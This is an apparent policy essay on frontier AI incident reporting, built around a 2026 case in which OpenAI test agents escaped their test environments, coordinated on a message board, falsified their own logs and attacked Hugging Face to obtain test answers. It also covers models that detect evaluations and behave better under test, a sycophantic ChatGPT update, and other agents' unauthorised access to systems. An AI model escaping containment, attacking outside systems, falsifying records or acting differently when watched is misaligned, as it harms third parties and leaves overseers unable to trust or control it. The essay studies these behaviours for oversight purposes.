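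Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, into an attack on a company by AI agents. The agents left each other messages on a message board and falsified parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 of them joined the attack. If each agent had failed independently, 700 would almost never have attacked the same company at the same time. A safety test of one agent working alone could not have shown how a group would behave.

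The Hugging Face breach had precursors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a technical report in which OpenAI acknowledged missing several warnings that its models were getting out of their test environments. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Agents falsifying their logs seems to fit that category, but METR did not publish this finding until about two weeks after the hearing. The exception for tests of deception probably does not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability. It is less clear whether the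 incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. They also object that a developer has to settle such questions before reporting, although the reports are meant to help officials settle them.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of this incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that EU law required a report but may not require one for future incidents. In late August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

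California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its general laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. To judge how often OpenAI loses control, a regulator would need to know how many tests it ran. Eighty failures would be a rate of one in 125 if OpenAI ran 10,000 tests, but one in 125,000 if it ran ten million. If a single weakness in the test environment caused most of the failures, they also provide much less evidence than 80 independent failures would.

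California's first annual report on critical safety incidents, due on 1 January 2027 under Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, could leave out the best-documented AI incident of 2026.

### What harm-based rules miss

If a thief copies the weights of a powerful model, he can remove its safeguards and use it for years. Under SB 53, the developer need not report the theft until it leads to death or injury. Similarly, if the police stop an attempt to develop a weapon with a model's help before anyone is hurt, it will normally not count as a critical safety incident. According to California's attorney general, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had used its models in attempts to develop conventional and biological weapons. A government would want to know about such thefts and attempts while it could still prevent the harm.

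GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes seven recommendations:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
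5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, which give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Most of these methods would have helped in the July incident. Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's, and better tracing might have shortened that gap. Because the agents falsified their logs, a data-retention rule should require a copy that agents cannot alter.

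The safe harbour is harder to design. NASA's reporting system for pilots shows that people report more when they don't fear punishment. OpenAI gave outsiders access and published a long account of its failures, and then California sued it. Whatever the merits of the suit, other developers may conclude that it is safer to say little. But blanket protection would let a careless company escape the consequences of its failures by reporting them. The pilots' system therefore excludes deliberate violations, and an AI version could also exclude a company that had ignored earlier warnings.

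Reporting near misses could also overwhelm officials with trivial cases. The NRC avoids this by screening out most of the reports it gets from nuclear plants. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a short notice first and a full report once they have dealt with the problem, with periodic reports for less urgent events. It is also hard to decide which events belong in the system. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, leave out attacks on the AI systems themselves, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be related to the harms they cover. The theft of a model's weights could therefore go unaddressed unless either a safety regulator or a security agency is clearly responsible for it.

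### Harms that build up slowly

Some harms consist of many events that are each too small to report. If an AI financial adviser makes a mistake that costs 20 million users $100 each, the total loss is $2 billion. It is arguable whether that is a "single incident" under SB 53, and no single customer would have much reason to complain.

A 2025 Polish study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues gives a more realistic example. Doctors at four centres had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. When they later worked without it, they found such growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had used AI. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. But if the doctors did lose skill, no incident report would have revealed it, because doctors sometimes miss growths anyway. The researchers found the decline by comparing rates across about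 1,400 procedures.

The EU's rules have a related gap. Tech Policy Press's *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticises draft EU guidance for considering only single agents and single failures, even though repeated interactions between AI systems can have cumulative effects. Regulators need regular surveys and comparison groups to detect these harms. For example, they could have some doctors work without AI for one week a month and compare the results.

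### Federal proposals

American companies had no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour as of September 2026, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but a model can behave dangerously without affecting its developer's share price. Senators were considering a bill that would require reports of attempts to evade human oversight and another proposal that would impose a duty of care on developers.

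The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would override the laws of California, New York and Illinois on incident reporting, transparency and audits. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that if a court struck down the bill's own transparency rules, the states' laws would remain overridden with nothing in their place. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) still described the federal government as grappling with these questions. The paper defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules, which makes the law's narrow definition of an incident more of a problem.

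### Precursors without an agreed accident path

The nuclear precursor method needs a step-by-step description of how a disaster could happen and a failure rate for each step. The EU code requires something like the description, since developers must set out the pathways by which a systemic risk could materialise. But nobody has reliable failure rates for most of the steps.

For example, agents that have escaped from a test might cause a disaster if they attack something many people depend on, they get in, and nobody stops them in time. One analyst might put these probabilities at 1%, 30% and 10%, for a score of 0.0003. Another might choose 20%, 50% and 50%, for a score of 0.05, which is about 170 times higher. Nothing in the Hugging Face record would show which analyst was closer.

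Developers could measure some of these probabilities. A company could stage 300 harmless escapes without warning the staff who monitor its agents, and count how many the staff caught within an hour. If they caught all 300, the rule of three would put the chance of missing a similar escape below 1%. Novel escapes might be harder to catch.

Until such data exist, investigators could at least record whether a dependable safeguard or luck prevented worse harm, as American officials do for near midair collisions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test. This goal probably limited the damage, but nobody had designed it as a safeguard.

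### Adding up everyone's backup plans

Governments and companies have begun to rehearse AI emergencies. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA led a tabletop exercise on an AI security incident with more than 50 experts. Leading developers have also agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how they use the agreement are unclear.

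AI has no exercise like the Bank of England's, in which firms state their plans and somebody adds them up. On Menlo's figures, a failure at Anthropic would interrupt 40% of business use, if spending roughly matches use. If every other supplier could take on 20% more work, together they could replace 12 of those 40 percentage points. About 70% of the interrupted work would still be left without a supplier, even if every customer had a contract with a second one.

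Financial supervisors are in the best position to try this. EU law already requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology suppliers. In November 2025 European supervisors used these registers to name 19 suppliers as critical, including the largest cloud companies but no specialist AI developer. A register can reveal a shared supplier, but supervisors running an exercise would also have to find out how much spare capacity the alternatives have and which tasks staff could still do by hand.

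### Staged release and harm before release

Developers have long released models in stages. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version. Companies now often give a new model to selected testers first.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed some of their bad ideas. A trial with a small share of users had not revealed the problem, because those users seemed to like the model. Correction after the full release worked fairly well. People complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within four days. Millions of people had already received the same flawed model, but users could see the flaw and OpenAI could reverse it.

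The Hugging Face incident happened while OpenAI was still testing the agents internally, so delaying their public release would not have protected Hugging Face. For a model that can act on the internet, staged release has to begin inside the company, with few agents and little access at first. Staged release also can't undo a mistaken decision to publish a model's weights, because the developer can't take them back.

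### Triggers that companies set for themselves

Leading developers have safety policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. In August 2026 OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. Such thresholds are meant to trigger this kind of response, and OpenAI acted before the public could use Astra.

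But the company chose the threshold, measured the result and decided what the pause would cover. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish such a policy, comply with it and explain any important change within 30 days. The law does not set the thresholds or stop a developer from weakening them.

Existing triggers also depend mostly on what a model can do. A trigger based on precursors could be simpler. For example, a confirmed escape from a test environment could oblige the company to stop similar tests until someone outside the team had approved a fix. If OpenAI had confirmed in May or June that its agents were escaping, such a rule might have prevented the July attack. The rule would also sometimes halt harmless tests, and the delay could be harmful if it held up work on defences.

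### Who investigates

METR and Redwood Research discovered much of what the public knows about how the agents behaved, but OpenAI limited what they could examine. According to Mission Local, their investigation covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, so it missed the irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how well it had responded, so their report provides good evidence about the agents but little about the company.

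An Illinois law of July 2026 requires independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. According to Dunne (2026), no other American jurisdiction requires them. An audit can check whether a company follows its own policy, but an accident investigator also needs the power to demand records. In September, 25 attorneys general asked Congress for government-led investigations that would have direct access to companies' records and publish their findings. These would resemble the NTSB's investigations, provided the investigators did not also write the rules.

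### When a model suspects a test

Tests can replace accident data only if a model behaves in the test as it would in use. The EU code calls this external validity. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which more laboratory tests would not have revealed.

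A language model can do this without being programmed to, because it can pick up clues that a situation is artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the researchers' human baseline. More capable models than those available in 2025 are likely to do better.

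Safety tests can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects 80% of tests but only 10% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 1% of tests and 4.5% of real tasks. Running more tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate. If the model recognised every test, it would get a perfect score, and the tests could not distinguish it from a safe model.

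In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief reduced covert actions. So although some of the improvement was probably real, nobody could say how much.

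Tests can still prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, since a model that completes a cyberattack in a test has that ability. They are weaker evidence that a model won't do something. To check whether it will, developers can use tasks copied from real work, look inside the model for signs that it classifies the task as a likely test, and compare the results with samples of its actual use.

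### The case for adaptation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for relying on adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and nearly as slowly. Models may improve quickly, but organisations still have to find uses for them, retrain people and change how they work. American factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because they had to be redesigned around it. The essay's main prediction concerns adoption, so rapid progress in AI research since it appeared does not refute it.

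They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would give regulators time to learn. They also think people can keep control of very capable systems by familiar means, such as limiting what the systems can access, monitoring them and being able to shut them down. Many defences do not depend on the model. For example, a bank can block a fraudulent payment whether a person or an AI wrote the email that led to it.

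Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restricting who may build powerful AI. They argue that if only a few companies may build it, everyone will depend on their models, and a flaw in one will do more damage. The argument matters for correlated harms because a strict licensing system could create the concentration that makes a shared failure so harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to collect better evidence on how people use AI and how it fails.

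Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related argument for gradual deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He argued that releasing a series of increasingly capable systems gives people and governments time to adjust, while keeping AI secret until it was very powerful would leave society to adapt all at once. The quick withdrawal of the flattering ChatGPT update supports this view, since OpenAI learned of a problem from millions of users that its own tests had missed.

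The argument about slow adoption has two weaknesses. First, software can spread before anyone checks it properly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when a 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Second, systems can harm people who haven't adopted them. OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, which had not chosen to use them.

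Resilience works against many AI harms, probably most of them by number. The disagreement is about whether some failures could be too large or too fast to recover from, and the absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence either way.

### What each side should expect to see

Other evidence could shift the argument much sooner:

| What to measure | If adaptation is working | If shared risks are growing |
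|---|---|---|
| Repeated failures | A fault found at one company seldom recurs elsewhere. | Known faults recur, at the same company or at its rivals. |
| Size of incidents | The largest incident is a small share of total losses. | A few incidents cause most of the losses. |
| Detection | Developers usually catch failures before outsiders do. | Victims or outsiders often catch them first. |
| Dependence | Customers can switch suppliers or manage without AI for a few days. | Essential services stop when one supplier fails. |
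| Safety tests | Models behave much the same in tests and in real use. | Models behave worse in real use, and the gap widens. |

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Hugging Face detected the attack and survived it, and OpenAI published an account and paused work on a later model, which fits the case for adaptation. But OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, and hundreds of agents failed together. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Similar failures at three companies look more like a shared weakness in how the industry tests its models than bad luck at one of them.
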